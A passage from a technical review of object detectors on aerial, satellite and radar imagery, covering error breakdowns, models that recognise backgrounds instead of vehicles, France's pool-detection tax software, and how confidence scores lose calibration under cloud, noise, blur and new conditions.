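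Average precision at an IoU cutoff of 0.5 rose in every case. The largest gain was from 81.6% to 95.0%, for ViTDet trained on a dataset called UGRC. The smallest was from 93.8% to 94.7%, for Faster R-CNN trained on DOTA, which the team counts as no notable change. (These scores are far higher than those in RWDS partly because there is only one class, vehicles, and because the team put an identical large square around every vehicle. A detection counts if its centre is within about 1.5 metres of the true centre.)

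However, these gains were measured on the generated images. They show that real photographs of Miami help a detector with generated pictures of cities, which is some evidence that the two have something in common. But a user needs to know whether a low score on generated cities predicts a low score on real ones. Scoring all nine models on labelled real images of each scene type would test this directly, by showing whether the same types score worst.

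The labels weaken the evidence further. Two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Moondream 2, proposed boxes for the generated images, and people accepted or rejected them, keeping 58.5%. Nobody drew boxes for vehicles that both models had missed, so a detector that found one would be penalised. The team labelled the Miami, Los Angeles and Phoenix images the same way. A detector retrained on them could therefore learn to make the same omissions and score better on the generated images without becoming better at finding vehicles.

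As a control, the team added equal numbers of randomly chosen images from LINZ (another aerial dataset) or COCO (everyday photos). For Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, this lowered the scores in most scene types, whereas the targeted images raised YOLOv8's score on urban scenes by as much as 11.7 points. The control rules out the idea that any extra images would have helped, but not the labelling explanation, because the labels in LINZ and COCO come from other sources.

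For now, generated images seem most useful for deciding which real images to collect first. A team that suspects its detector is weak in snowy industrial areas could generate a few hundred such scenes in a day and look for obvious failures. It would still need real winter images to measure how often the detector is right, because a generated image has no true ground scale and doesn't record the effects of a real sensor or real haze.

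## Which objects are mistaken for which

A low mAP or F1 shows that a detector makes mistakes, but not which ones. It may give a real object the wrong class, report an object where there is none, miss an object, or put a box in the wrong place. These errors have different causes, and people who use the results may care about only some of them.

### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose two detectors each draw 100 boxes on images that contain 100 vehicles (60 cars and 40 trucks). Each gets 60 boxes right, so both have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.60.

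| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 60 | 60 |
| Real vehicle, wrong class | 30 | 2 |
| Right class, badly placed box | 5 | 3 |
| Box with no vehicle there | 5 | 35 |
| Vehicles missed altogether | 5 | 35 |

Detector A finds nearly every vehicle but often gets the class wrong. A relief team counting the vehicles that have reached a shelter could use it as is. Detector B rarely confuses cars with trucks, but it misses 35 vehicles and puts 35 boxes on empty ground.

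A confusion matrix shows which classes a detector mixes up. Each row is what was really there, and each column is what the detector reported. Detector A's might look like this:

| | Labelled "car" | Labelled "truck" | No well-placed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars (60) | 50 | 4 | 6 |
| Real trucks (40) | 26 | 10 | 4 |
| No vehicle, or badly placed box | 8 | 2 | – |

The detector labels 26 trucks as cars but only 4 cars as trucks. A truck count based on its labels would therefore be 16 instead of 40.

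*TIDE* (2020) introduced a toolbox that sorts a detector's errors automatically. Adeniji (2026) gives its thresholds in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*. A classification error is a box with the wrong class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object. A localisation error is a box with the right class and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. A background error is a box with an IoU below 0.1 with every object. The toolbox has separate categories for duplicates, for boxes that have the wrong class and are also poorly located, and for missed objects.

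These limits work better for large objects than for small ones. Suppose a car measures 15 by 6 pixels at a GSD of 0.3 metres. If the predicted box is off by 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the IoU is 0.14 and the toolbox counts the box as badly placed. If it is off by 5 pixels, or 1.5 metres on the ground, the IoU is 0.06 and the toolbox counts a false alarm on empty ground and a missed car. Some of the "background" errors in satellite images may therefore be misplaced boxes around real objects.

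The categories describe errors in the output, not their causes. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that localisation errors mostly came from the part of the detector that assigns classes. This could happen if the detector scores a well-placed box too low and then deletes it as a duplicate of a worse-placed one.

Breaking down a detector's errors by type is useful for choosing fixes. *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) describes two fixes for training on poor labels. Correcting the positions of the labelled boxes greatly reduced localisation errors and gave an average precision of 72.1% at an IoU cutoff of 0.5. Adding a step that finds unlabelled objects in the training images raised this only to 73.3%, but the breakdown showed that the gain came from fewer missed objects. A search team might value that reduction even though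 the overall gain was small.

### Similar types and overlapping labels

Some classes differ by only a few pixels in overhead images. An Airbus A330-300 and a Boeing 787-9 have almost the same wingspan, and their lengths differ by less than a metre out of about 63. That difference in length is roughly 3 pixels at a GSD of 0.3 metres and 1 pixel at 0.8 metres, which helps explain why Ciolino and Maddox's detector got more aircraft types wrong on coarser images. *FAIR1M* (2021), one of the datasets used in Tsourveloudis's benchmark, has more than a million objects with fine-grained labels of this kind.

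How well networks tell similar objects apart also depends on the viewing angle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to distinguish 40 models of civilian vehicle in small, cropped radar images from the ATRNet-STAR dataset. (SAR stands for synthetic aperture radar, the usual technique for radar images of the ground.) Networks trained at a single angle were right 83–89% of the time on images from that angle. Across all combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test image's angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

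Training on more angles didn't help when the number of images stayed the same. For test images taken 45 degrees below the horizontal, training only at 30 degrees gave 71.0%, while splitting the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9%.

Other confusions come from the labels. "Vehicle" is an accurate label for a hatchback, but it counts as the wrong class if the annotators chose "small car". LAE-80C has both classes. If every car is labelled "vehicle" in one of its source datasets and "small car" in another, a detector can get both right only by identifying which dataset an image came from, perhaps from its sharpness or colours. Training on the mixture may well reward this, but it does not help on new images.

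A simple check is to merge the overlapping classes and score the detector again. Merging cars and trucks into "vehicle" raises detector A's precision from 0.60 to 0.90. Merging classes would probably help Grounding DINO much less on LAE-80C, because it missed most of the objects.

### When the roof hides the function

A school, a clinic and an office can all have the same flat roof, because they differ in what people do inside. Consistent with this, SAM 3 recognised no schools from above but succeeded with parking lots, whose use is visible. Better models will recognise some schools, but no detector can tell a school from another building when the two look the same in the image.

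Human analysts handle this problem by looking at the surroundings. A playground and a line of buses suggest a school, while a perimeter fence and rows of identical trucks suggest a barracks. These clues help but can mislead. A boarding school and a barracks may both have long buildings around a yard, with a running track beside them. If a school moves into a former barracks, the layout still suggests a barracks, and a current list of schools helps more than a sharper image.

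Models learn to use surroundings too. Unlike an analyst, a model may rely on surroundings that have no sensible connection with the object.

### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

The best-documented case involves MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that two US defence research bodies released in the late 1990s. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) call it the standard benchmark in the field but point out its weaknesses. In the usual test, networks learn from images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, and now score about 99% when naming the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees.

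Shaya blanked out a 96-pixel square in the middle of every 128-pixel-wide image, covering the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining 16-pixel border of ground. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With a 64-pixel square, which left more of the ground near the vehicle visible, accuracy was 74.9%, so the useful information isn't only in the ground right beside the vehicle.

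Bare ground can identify a vehicle only if each vehicle type appears on its own kind of ground in both the training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that MSTAR's backgrounds match between the two sets, so a network that learns the background loses little accuracy on the standard test. The details of the collection aren't public, but the backgrounds probably match because each vehicle stood on the same spot for both sets of images.

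This doesn't prove that a network trained on whole images doesn't use the vehicle, because Shaya's network was trained only on the background. Another network, given only a 64-pixel square around the vehicle, scored 98.5%, so the vehicle alone is enough for a nearly perfect score.

Shaya summarises two older experiments that give better evidence of what ordinary training produces. Belloni and colleagues removed the background from the test images of a normally trained network, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. When they hid the vehicle instead, accuracy was 27%. Some of that loss may come from the blank areas, which the network had never seen in training. Geng and colleagues swapped in different backgrounds, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. So a large part of the 99% seems to depend on familiar backgrounds.

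Schumacher and colleagues had already warned in 2004 and 2005 against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. Newer data hasn't removed the problem. ATRNet-STAR covers five kinds of scene, and Shaya ran the same tests on it, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Surroundings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 |
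| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 |

The 63.3% is far above the 2.5% that guessing among 40 models would give, but it may be somewhat inflated. The dataset's official split assigns images to training and testing at random, and Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A network could have seen almost the same patch of ground in training before being tested on it.

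In the last row, the networks were trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil, then tested on factories, city streets and woodland. Hiding the surroundings raised accuracy by 8 points, so the background had become misleading. But this test doesn't show that the background explains the whole collapse, because accuracy with the surroundings hidden still fell from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. Vehicles may look different in the new scenes, for instance because echoes bounce off nearby walls. The masking also left a good deal of ground visible. The window was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box is 45, so about two-thirds of the window wasn't vehicle.

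Pretraining on radar images didn't reduce reliance on the background. SARATR-X, a general-purpose encoder pretrained on about 180,000 such images, matched the first network's 99.1% on whole MSTAR images but still scored 79.2% with the vehicle hidden. Two models with the same whole-image score can therefore differ in how much they rely on the background. Shaya recommends publishing the vehicle-hidden and surroundings-hidden scores beside every whole-image score. This takes two extra training runs and seems well worth doing.

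### The French search for swimming pools

French homeowners pay more property tax if they have a pool, and some don't declare it. In 2021 the tax authority, the DGFiP, began developing software with Google and the consultancy Capgemini to find undeclared pools in aerial photos. A 2024 French Senate report describes how the software works. A neural network assigns each pixel to a class such as building, unbuilt land or water, and the software turns the resulting patches into outlines. It then compares these outlines with the land register and planning declarations. An official checks every mismatch, and if the pool is real, the authority asks the owner to declare it.

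During the trial in nine departments, the CGT union put the error rate as high as 30% in some cases, according to The Connexion's *How French tax authorities are tracking undeclared swimming pools*. The union said the software had mistaken blue farm tarpaulins, groups of solar panels and industrial tanks for pools. ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud* reports that a second union, Solidaires, put the errors at 3 to 4 pools in 10. Neither figure comes with a count of images or boxes. The unions were also fighting for surveyors' jobs. The DGFiP replied that the rate varied between departments and did not show how the finished tool would perform.

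The union's complaints cover several kinds of error. A tarpaulin taken for a pool is a false alarm, and a pool hidden by the shadow of a tree is a miss. In another case the software measured a pool at 56 square metres when it was 28. If the outline contained the whole pool, its IoU was exactly 0.5, so an evaluator using the common cutoff would count it as correct. An owner billed for twice the area would disagree. (The DGFiP said it relied on the owner's declaration or an official's measurement, not on the algorithm alone.)

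France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, confirmed in *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024) that the software produced many false positives, which staff had to remove, and had a larger margin of error than surveyors. It did not give a rate for these errors. It also found that the trial had added 20,356 pools to the tax rolls, an increase of 5.7%.

Checking detections against tax records removes real pools whose owners already pay tax on them, but no tarpaulins, so false detections make up a larger share of what staff review. The 5.7% increase implies that about 357,000 pools were already on the rolls. If 30% of the mismatches that reached staff were false, they rejected about 8,700 to confirm the 20,356. If the software also found most of the declared pools, about 97% of everything it marked as a pool was one. Both figures could be true of the same detector,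 but the 30% determines the staff's workload.

The trial brought in €4.4 million of recurring tax in 2022 and €5.7 million in arrears, against a forecast of €130 million a year. The DGFiP extended the search to the rest of mainland France in 2023, and the Sénat gives a total of about 150,000 potentially taxable pools. The Connexion's *Tax authorities discover 120,000 undeclared swimming pools in France* reports fewer, perhaps because it counts pools found rather than candidates. In 2026 the authority was expanding the search to house extensions, according to The Connexion's *French tax authorities expand AI checks for undeclared property expansions*. Extensions will probably be harder to detect, since a new one can look much like the roof it adjoins.

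### Objects with no class of their own

The pool software had no class for tarpaulins. "Unbuilt land" would have been an acceptable label, but a smooth blue rectangle of tarpaulin looks more like pool water than a field. Any detector with a fixed list of classes can only give an unfamiliar object a known label or treat it as background.

The label can also come with a high score. Many detectors compute a raw number *z* for each class and convert these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

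$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a detector can label objects only as car, bus, truck or background, and the image contains an excavator. The raw numbers are 4 for truck, 2 for background, 1 for bus and 0 for car, which the softmax formula turns into a score of 0.83 for truck. Subtracting 5 from every number would make the evidence for each class much weaker, but the score would still be 0.83 because it depends only on the differences between the numbers. A high score can therefore mean that the object looks more like a truck than like any of the other classes, even if it doesn't look much like a truck.

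Some detectors score each class separately, so every score can be low at once. This helps when a new object lacks the features that a known class depends on, but not much with the tarpaulin, which has the right colour and shape.

A detector may treat unfamiliar objects as background, as Huseljic and colleagues found with everyday photos, but it is more likely to label those that resemble a class it was trained on. Shaya has the closest measurement for overhead images. The networks trained on all 40 vehicle models, but 10 of the models had no training images from the test angle, so these 10 were unknown only from that angle.

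With a 45-degree gap between the two angles, a network correctly named the 10 models it had not been trained on from the test angle 9.0% of the time. Accuracy on these 10 was 22.4% when the training images showed none of the 40 models from that angle, so adding test-angle images of the other 30 made the network worse at recognising the 10. It mistook 89.5% of the images of the 10 for one of the 30. These mistakes made up 98% of its errors on the 10, compared with the 77% expected if its wrong answers had been random. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to associate the look of the test angle with the 30 models it had been trained on from there. With a 15-degree gap the effect nearly disappeared, with accuracy at 68.6% instead of 71.0%.

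Accuracy on the other 30 models at the test angle was between 69% and 86%, so a user would have had little reason for suspicion. Shaya calls the wrong answers "confident", but the published results include only the labels the networks chose, without their scores.

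## Why confidence scores stop matching accuracy

An analyst could catch wrong labels like those in Shaya's tests if they came with low confidence scores. But the scores are not necessarily low, because a network's score does not measure how familiar the image is.

### What the score measures

The features that an encoder computes for an image, or for one region of it, work like a set of coordinates, so each image becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training places boundaries in this space, with most trucks on one side of the truck boundary and most other things on the other. A detector that scores each class separately computes its truck score with the sigmoid function:

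$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kd}}$$

Here *d* is the distance from the point to the boundary, positive on the truck side, and *k* is a constant learned in training that controls how steeply the score rises. At the boundary the score is 0.5. The softmax function, which gave the excavator its truck score, works the same way for each pair of classes, so the ratio between the truck and bus scores depends only on the point's distance from the boundary between them.

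Suppose *k* is 1 and the trucks in the training images all lie between 1 and 4 units from the boundary, so their scores run from 0.73 to 0.98. An unfamiliar roof 8 units from the boundary on the same side would score 0.9997. The formula has no term for the distance to the nearest training image, so a point far from all of them can score higher than every truck in the training set. A point can also move any distance parallel to the boundary, away from all the training images, and keep the same score.

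Confidence scores tend to be reliable on familiar images because training adjusts the decision boundary, and how steeply scores change across it, until the scores roughly fit the labels. On images unlike the training set, the scores are extrapolations, which may or may not be too high. For example, blur might move a truck towards the boundary and lower its score to 0.5, which would reasonably reflect the added uncertainty. Experiments are needed to find out whether scores more often fall like this or stay too high.

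### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues ran the fullest experiments on overhead imagery, testing 16 encoders. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on everyday photos, mainly from the ImageNet collection, and one was a baseline with random filters and no pretraining. The team kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained only a small final part for each task. Four datasets required one label per image, such as a type of land use, and five required a label for every pixel, such as "building".

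The researchers then used software to damage the test images at five grades of severity. Simulated cloud and shadow covered about 20% of an image at grade 1 and all of it at grade 5. Added noise imitated a camera sensor that receives too little light. Motion blur averaged each pixel with its neighbours along a line, 3 pixels long at grade 1 and 21 at grade 5. This table gives average results on the four datasets with one label per image.

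| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, pretrained on overhead images | ECE, pretrained on everyday photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, grade 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, grade 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, grade 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

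Nearly every model became overconfident, and more so as the damage increased, because scores fell much more slowly than accuracy. The average score can exceed accuracy by no more than the expected calibration error (ECE), so it was at most about 0.69 under grade 3 cloud and 0.65 under grade 5, and probably close to those values. So while accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15, the average score probably fell only from about 0.84 to about 0.65.

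Some of the lost accuracy was unavoidable, because nobody can classify a field through thick cloud, but the high confidence scores were avoidable. A calibrated model that gets no useful information from an image should give its best guess a score of about 0.1 with ten equally common classes, and about 0.02 with 45.

Good calibration on undamaged images did not predict good calibration under cloud. Swin-Tiny, an encoder pretrained on everyday photos, had the worst expected calibration error (ECE) of the 16 encoders on undamaged images (0.064) but the best under grade 3 cloud (0.09). The ECE of TerraMind, a geospatial foundation model, rose from 0.027 to 0.51. The published rank correlation of 0.07 means that about 64 of the 120 possible pairs of encoders kept their order, compared with 60 expected by chance. The exact figure is uncertain with so few encoders, but their order was also poorly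 preserved under noise and blur.

Encoders pretrained on overhead images were as accurate and as well calibrated as the other encoders on undamaged images, but they had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) at every grade of every kind of damage. Some encoders used extra wavelength bands on two of the datasets, which might have distorted the comparison. On the other two datasets, every encoder received the same ordinary colour images, and average ECE under grade 3 cloud was still 0.44 for the overhead group, compared with 0.25 for the other group.

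The results for labelling pixels point the same way, with a smaller difference. From undamaged images to the heaviest blur, the calibration error grew on average 4.75-fold for the overhead group and 3.47-fold for the other. Under the heaviest noise it grew 8.30-fold and 7.34-fold. (The team left cloud out of these tests because one dataset has real clouds among its labels.)

Lehmann and colleagues also retrained the final part on between 1% and 75% of the available images, and calibration was worst with the least data. Encoders that were more accurate with 75% of the data mostly stayed more accurate with 1%, but their calibration rankings changed a great deal. A relief agency with a few dozen labelled images should therefore trust its model's scores less than the published figures suggest, even if the weather stays the same.

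Most users would throw away a fully clouded image, so they may seldom face damage this severe. The study cites EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes of place, sensor and date, on which models lost roughly 15% to 20% of their performance. Among the simulated conditions in the table, grade 3 blur comes closest to that loss, with accuracy 21% lower than on undamaged images. At that grade of blur, the average ECE was 0.17 for the overhead group and 0.07 for the other. These ECE values may be better guesses for an ordinary change of region than the more extreme figures for cloud, though a new region is very different from a blurred image.

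### Features that keep their arrangement

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the overhead encoders produce features that change too little when an image is degraded. If pretraining rewards features that ignore disturbances, a clouded image gets much the same features as a clear one. The final part of the detector then computes similar raw numbers, so the confidence score stays high.

To test this, the team used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the features of a set of images are arranged before and after damage. CKA is 1 if the arrangement is unchanged and near 0 if the two are unrelated. It averaged about 0.82 for the overhead encoders and about 0.61 for the others. As the damage went from grade 1 to grade 5, CKA fell from 0.93 to 0.71 for the overhead encoders and from 0.83 to 0.40 for the others.

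The scores were consistent with the hypothesis. In the photo-pretrained group, images whose features moved further tended to get lower scores (a correlation of about −0.17). In the overhead group, movement and score were almost unrelated (−0.07). About 14% of the overhead group's test images had large movement, a score above 0.9 and a wrong label, compared with 6% in the photo-pretrained group. More rigid encoders also tended to have larger increases in ECE in all 15 combinations of damage and grade, although the link was statistically significant in only six.

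The evidence is a correlation across a small set of encoders. The encoders pretrained on everyday photos also differ from the overhead encoders in architecture, size and training recipe. Pretraining on everyday photos often includes deliberately blurred and recoloured images, so those encoders may have already learned to handle degraded images. Panopticon, an overhead encoder, is an exception to the pattern, with rigid features (0.79) but the smallest share of these high-scoring errors (3%). The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would train matched encoders that differ only in their pretraining images.

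The hypothesis also doesn't explain the wrong labels. If the features had hardly moved, the labels should have stayed right. The features probably did move, but in a way CKA doesn't detect. If cloud shifts the features of every image by the same amount in the same direction, their arrangement stays "rigid" and CKA stays at 1, but they may all cross a decision boundary. The images would then get wrong labels with high scores.

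### Temperature scaling, ensembles and Gaussian processes

Engineers have several standard ways to improve scores. The cheapest is temperature scaling, which divides every raw number *z* by one constant *T* before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With *T* = 2, the excavator's raw numbers of 4, 2, 1 and 0 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and its truck score falls from 0.83 to 0.58. "Truck" still comes first, so the label and the accuracy stay the same. To choose *T*, an engineer runs the finished model on labelled images it didn't train on, tries different values and keeps the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall. That *T* then applies to every later image.

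Lehmann and colleagues chose the temperature *T* using 400 undamaged images per dataset, since users seldom have labelled examples of the damage they will encounter. Under grade 3 cloud, scaling changed the overhead group's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.400 to 0.403 and the other group's from 0.241 to 0.251. This lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the models were already nearly calibrated on undamaged images and a constant fitted to clear images contains no information about cloud.

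Scaling even raised Swin-Tiny's ECE under grade 3 cloud by 0.069. One explanation is that its scores were too low for clear images but suited cloudy ones, and scaling then raised them. If so, Swin-Tiny was the best-calibrated encoder under cloud partly by luck. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) found the same problem with everyday images, where standard corrections gave very low errors on familiar images but left models increasingly overconfident as the images changed.

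An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained models. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models give an object probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.25 of being a truck. The average is 0.6, well below the two highest scores. If all five give 0.95, the average is 0.95 even when the object isn't a truck.

Each ensemble in this study consisted of five linear heads on the same frozen encoder, so all five received identical features and their predictions had little room to differ. Under grade 3 cloud, the ensembles lowered the overhead group's average ECE from 0.40 to 0.36. With the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE at grade 3 but raised it at grade 5. The team also trained the five heads with a different optimisation method from the single head, so some of the improvement may not come from averaging. Ensembles of whole networks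 could do better, though *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) suggests they would not fully solve the problem, since its ensemble of detectors for three-dimensional street scenes was still overconfident.

A Gaussian-process head replaces the single boundary with a whole distribution of boundaries that fit the training images. Near those images the plausible boundaries agree. Further away they fan out, so an unfamiliar point may be far on the truck side of one boundary and on the wrong side of another. Fitting starts from a small set of representative points, which keeps the calculation manageable. For each new image, the head then computes an average raw number *m* and a variance *v* that measures the disagreement. For two classes, a standard approximation of the resulting score is

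$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}}$$

With *m* = 4, the score is 0.98 when there is no disagreement and 0.79 when the variance is 20. This head comes closest to including the missing term for familiarity.

The head also had the largest effect in the study. Under severe cloud, it roughly halved the ECE at similar accuracy. But it tripled the ECE on undamaged images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, which is a poor trade-off for anyone whose images are mostly clear. This higher error also suggests that the head may lower scores on all images, which would help under cloud even if the head didn't detect that an image was unusual. It was also harder to fit. The first version gave unstable results for several encoders, and the working version needed extra tuning.

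### Setting aside the low scores

If the scores can't be corrected, a user might still rely on their order and send the lowest-scored predictions to a person, which is called selective prediction. Lehmann and colleagues set aside the 10% of images with the lowest scores and measured how much accuracy improved on the rest. It improved on undamaged images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased, and under noise it became slightly negative for three of the overhead encoders.

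Part of that decline follows from the lower accuracy alone. When accuracy is 84%, discarding the 10 lowest-scored answers in every 100 would, with a perfect ranking, remove only wrong answers and leave 84 right out of 90, a gain of 9 points. At 15% accuracy, the same ranking would leave 15 right out of 90, a gain of less than 2 points, so no score could have done much better at grade 5.

The study's other measure, which is fairer, compares the model's ordering with one in which every right answer scores above every wrong answer. A value of 0 is perfect. The average was 0.038 on undamaged images, 0.187 under grade 3 cloud and 0.201 under grade 5. The definition implies that randomly shuffled scores would give at most about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at those levels of accuracy. The order of the scores was therefore much less useful under cloud, but at grade 3 it was still much better than random.

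This makes the study's conclusion that abstention can't avoid the errors a little too strong for moderate damage, but the conclusion holds for the worst errors. In about 10% of all test images, the features moved a lot and the model gave a wrong label with a score above 0.9. A rule that sends everything below 0.9 to a person would miss all of these images.

### Detectors on everyday and street images

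Lehmann and colleagues tested classifiers, not detectors, and did not fine-tune the encoders (train their weights further for the task). The calibration of fine-tuned models on damaged images therefore remains unknown. Detectors may behave differently because they can treat a region as background, whereas the classifiers had to choose one of their classes even for a white rectangle of cloud.

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, found that detectors usually give lower scores in images that contain no familiar objects. They ran four detectors trained on COCO on 45,000 photos that contained COCO's classes and 110,000 that contained none, and averaged the three highest scores in each image. When one image of each kind was picked at random, the one without COCO's classes had the lower average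 about 94% of the time. That figure exceeded 99% for pictures of house numbers but was about 85% for ordinary photos of other objects, which look more like the training images. Scores also fell as they added more fog, blur and noise.

The researchers credit training with discouraging high scores on anything unfamiliar, because a detector's classifier trains on regions with objects and on perhaps 1,000 times as many without any. This is helpful, but it can also push a real object's score below the threshold, and then the user sees no box.

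Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on one collection of street scenes, set its confidence threshold using similar images, and tested it on another collection that included night and bad weather. According to figures quoted in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), 13% of the detector's boxes were wrong and it missed 58% of the objects, even though a box needed an overlap (IoU) of only 0.1 to count as a match.

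Taylor and colleagues measured the effect of a fixed confidence threshold with a YOLOv8x detector trained on COCO. They aimed to miss no more than 20% of objects. With a threshold that met this target on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. On a separate set of bad-weather photos, it missed 25% in fog when a single threshold was used for all conditions. Lowering the threshold could bring the misses at night back to 20%, but the detector then drew between 43 and 117 false boxes per image, too many for practical use.

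A lower threshold can only recover objects that the network found but scored too low. In an example from Huseljic and colleagues, DETR gave a giraffe near a fence a slightly higher probability of being background than of being a giraffe. Changes to the later scoring steps can't recover an object that no candidate region covers, as Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) point out in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detectors moved to new conditions.

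Calibration measured only on the boxes a detector outputs can improve even as detection gets worse. After correcting the street detector's scores, Oksuz and colleagues added simulated fog, noise and blur to the test images. Its localisation-aware ECE improved from 9.5% to 7.2%, but a combined measure of missed objects, false boxes and loosely fitting boxes worsened from 73% to 83%. The detector could decline the most badly damaged images, and the figures for the altered images exclude those it declined.

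The remaining boxes are also often overconfident, even in familiar conditions. Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, found detectors poorly calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Moving to a new kind of image still makes a difference. In *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021), a detector trained on computer-generated streets was poorly calibrated on real ones, while one trained on the real streets was much better calibrated.

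Simple corrections help detectors more than they helped Lehmann's classifiers, because much of the detectors' error is already there on familiar images. Oksuz and colleagues adjusted Faster R-CNN's scores with a straight line fitted on COCO images, and its localisation-aware ECE on the unfamiliar photos with COCO's classes fell from 43.3% to 17.7%. Faster R-CNN's scores reflect only the class, while this measure also counts how well the box fits, and the line mostly fixed that mismatch rather than adapting the scores to the new photos. ATSS, a detector whose scores already include an estimate of the fit, got slightly worse after correction, going from 15.7% to 16.8%.

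Such corrections can also work well without retraining the detector. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a rising curve to the scores of a finished detector, and its D-ECE on COCO was more than 7 percentage points lower than that of Cal-DETR, a method that changes the training itself. According to Taylor and colleagues' review, the same kind of curve reduced a localisation-aware calibration error on street images with artificial fog from 18.5% to 10.0%, although it did not make the boxes more accurate.

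*Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024) reports that training on more varied versions of the images made a detector more accurate in new conditions but worsened its calibration in both new and familiar conditions. Adding a training step that made the detector's outputs agree across those versions improved both accuracy and calibration in new conditions.

### Detectors on overhead imagery

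Few researchers have measured how well overhead detectors' confidence scores match their accuracy. Zhang and Su measured this for a YOLOv8 detector on HIT-UAV, the thermal drone benchmark, where a typical person covers 12 by 19 pixels. They note that earlier work on this benchmark tested accuracy but not the reliability of the scores.

Their detector was fairly well calibrated at first, with a localisation-aware expected calibration error of 6.5% to 6.9% across three groups that differed in how clearly people stood out from the ground. They then added a common training term that pushes a box's score towards 1 if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5 and towards 0 otherwise. The error rose in all three groups, to between 6.8% and 7.6%.

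The problem was the definition of a correct box. The smallest people in the images cover about 4 by 12 pixels. A box of the right size that is off by 2 pixels sideways and 1 pixel down has an IoU of only 0.30, so the detector is trained to give it a low score even though the box is plainly on the person. Zhang and Su replaced IoU with a measure based on pixel distance relative to the size of a typical person. By this measure, 84% of matched boxes with an IoU below 0.5 were correct. Training with it gave a lower calibration error than training with IoU and barely changed mAP.

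A method meant to correct overconfidence can make a drone detector underconfident about the smallest people, whom a search team is most likely to overlook. The 84% figure depends on accepting Zhang and Su's measure. The boxes in question were typically 4.5 pixels off, which is accurate enough to send someone to look but not to measure a roof.

They also found that the confidence scores changed when they moved people onto different thermal backgrounds. In the group where people stood out least, training on images that kept people on their original backgrounds gave a calibration error 2.3 percentage points higher, without lowering mAP. A detector's scores could therefore become less reliable over new terrain without any drop in its mAP. But the training and test images came from the same collection, so these results don't show how large the error would be with a new camera or in another country.

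Evidence on mapping small buildings is hard to use. *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) found especially poor calibration on SpaceNet7 (SN-7), a satellite dataset in which buildings span only a few pixels, but it left background pixels out of the calculation, which inflates the measured error. Lehmann and colleagues excluded the same dataset because 15 very different encoders scored within 0.03 of each other.

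We can only use related evidence to predict how a vehicle detector would perform if moved from Texas to Delhi. The street-scene results suggest that it would miss more vehicles at its old threshold, and the classifier results suggest that it would score the boxes it did draw too highly. Both would fit the Air Force test, where stated confidence was far above the success rate, but the account of that test has too little detail to confirm either.

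### Rare objects

As in the earlier truck example, scores also become too high where objects are rarer, even if every object looks exactly as it did in training. A short calculation gives the size of the change for each score.

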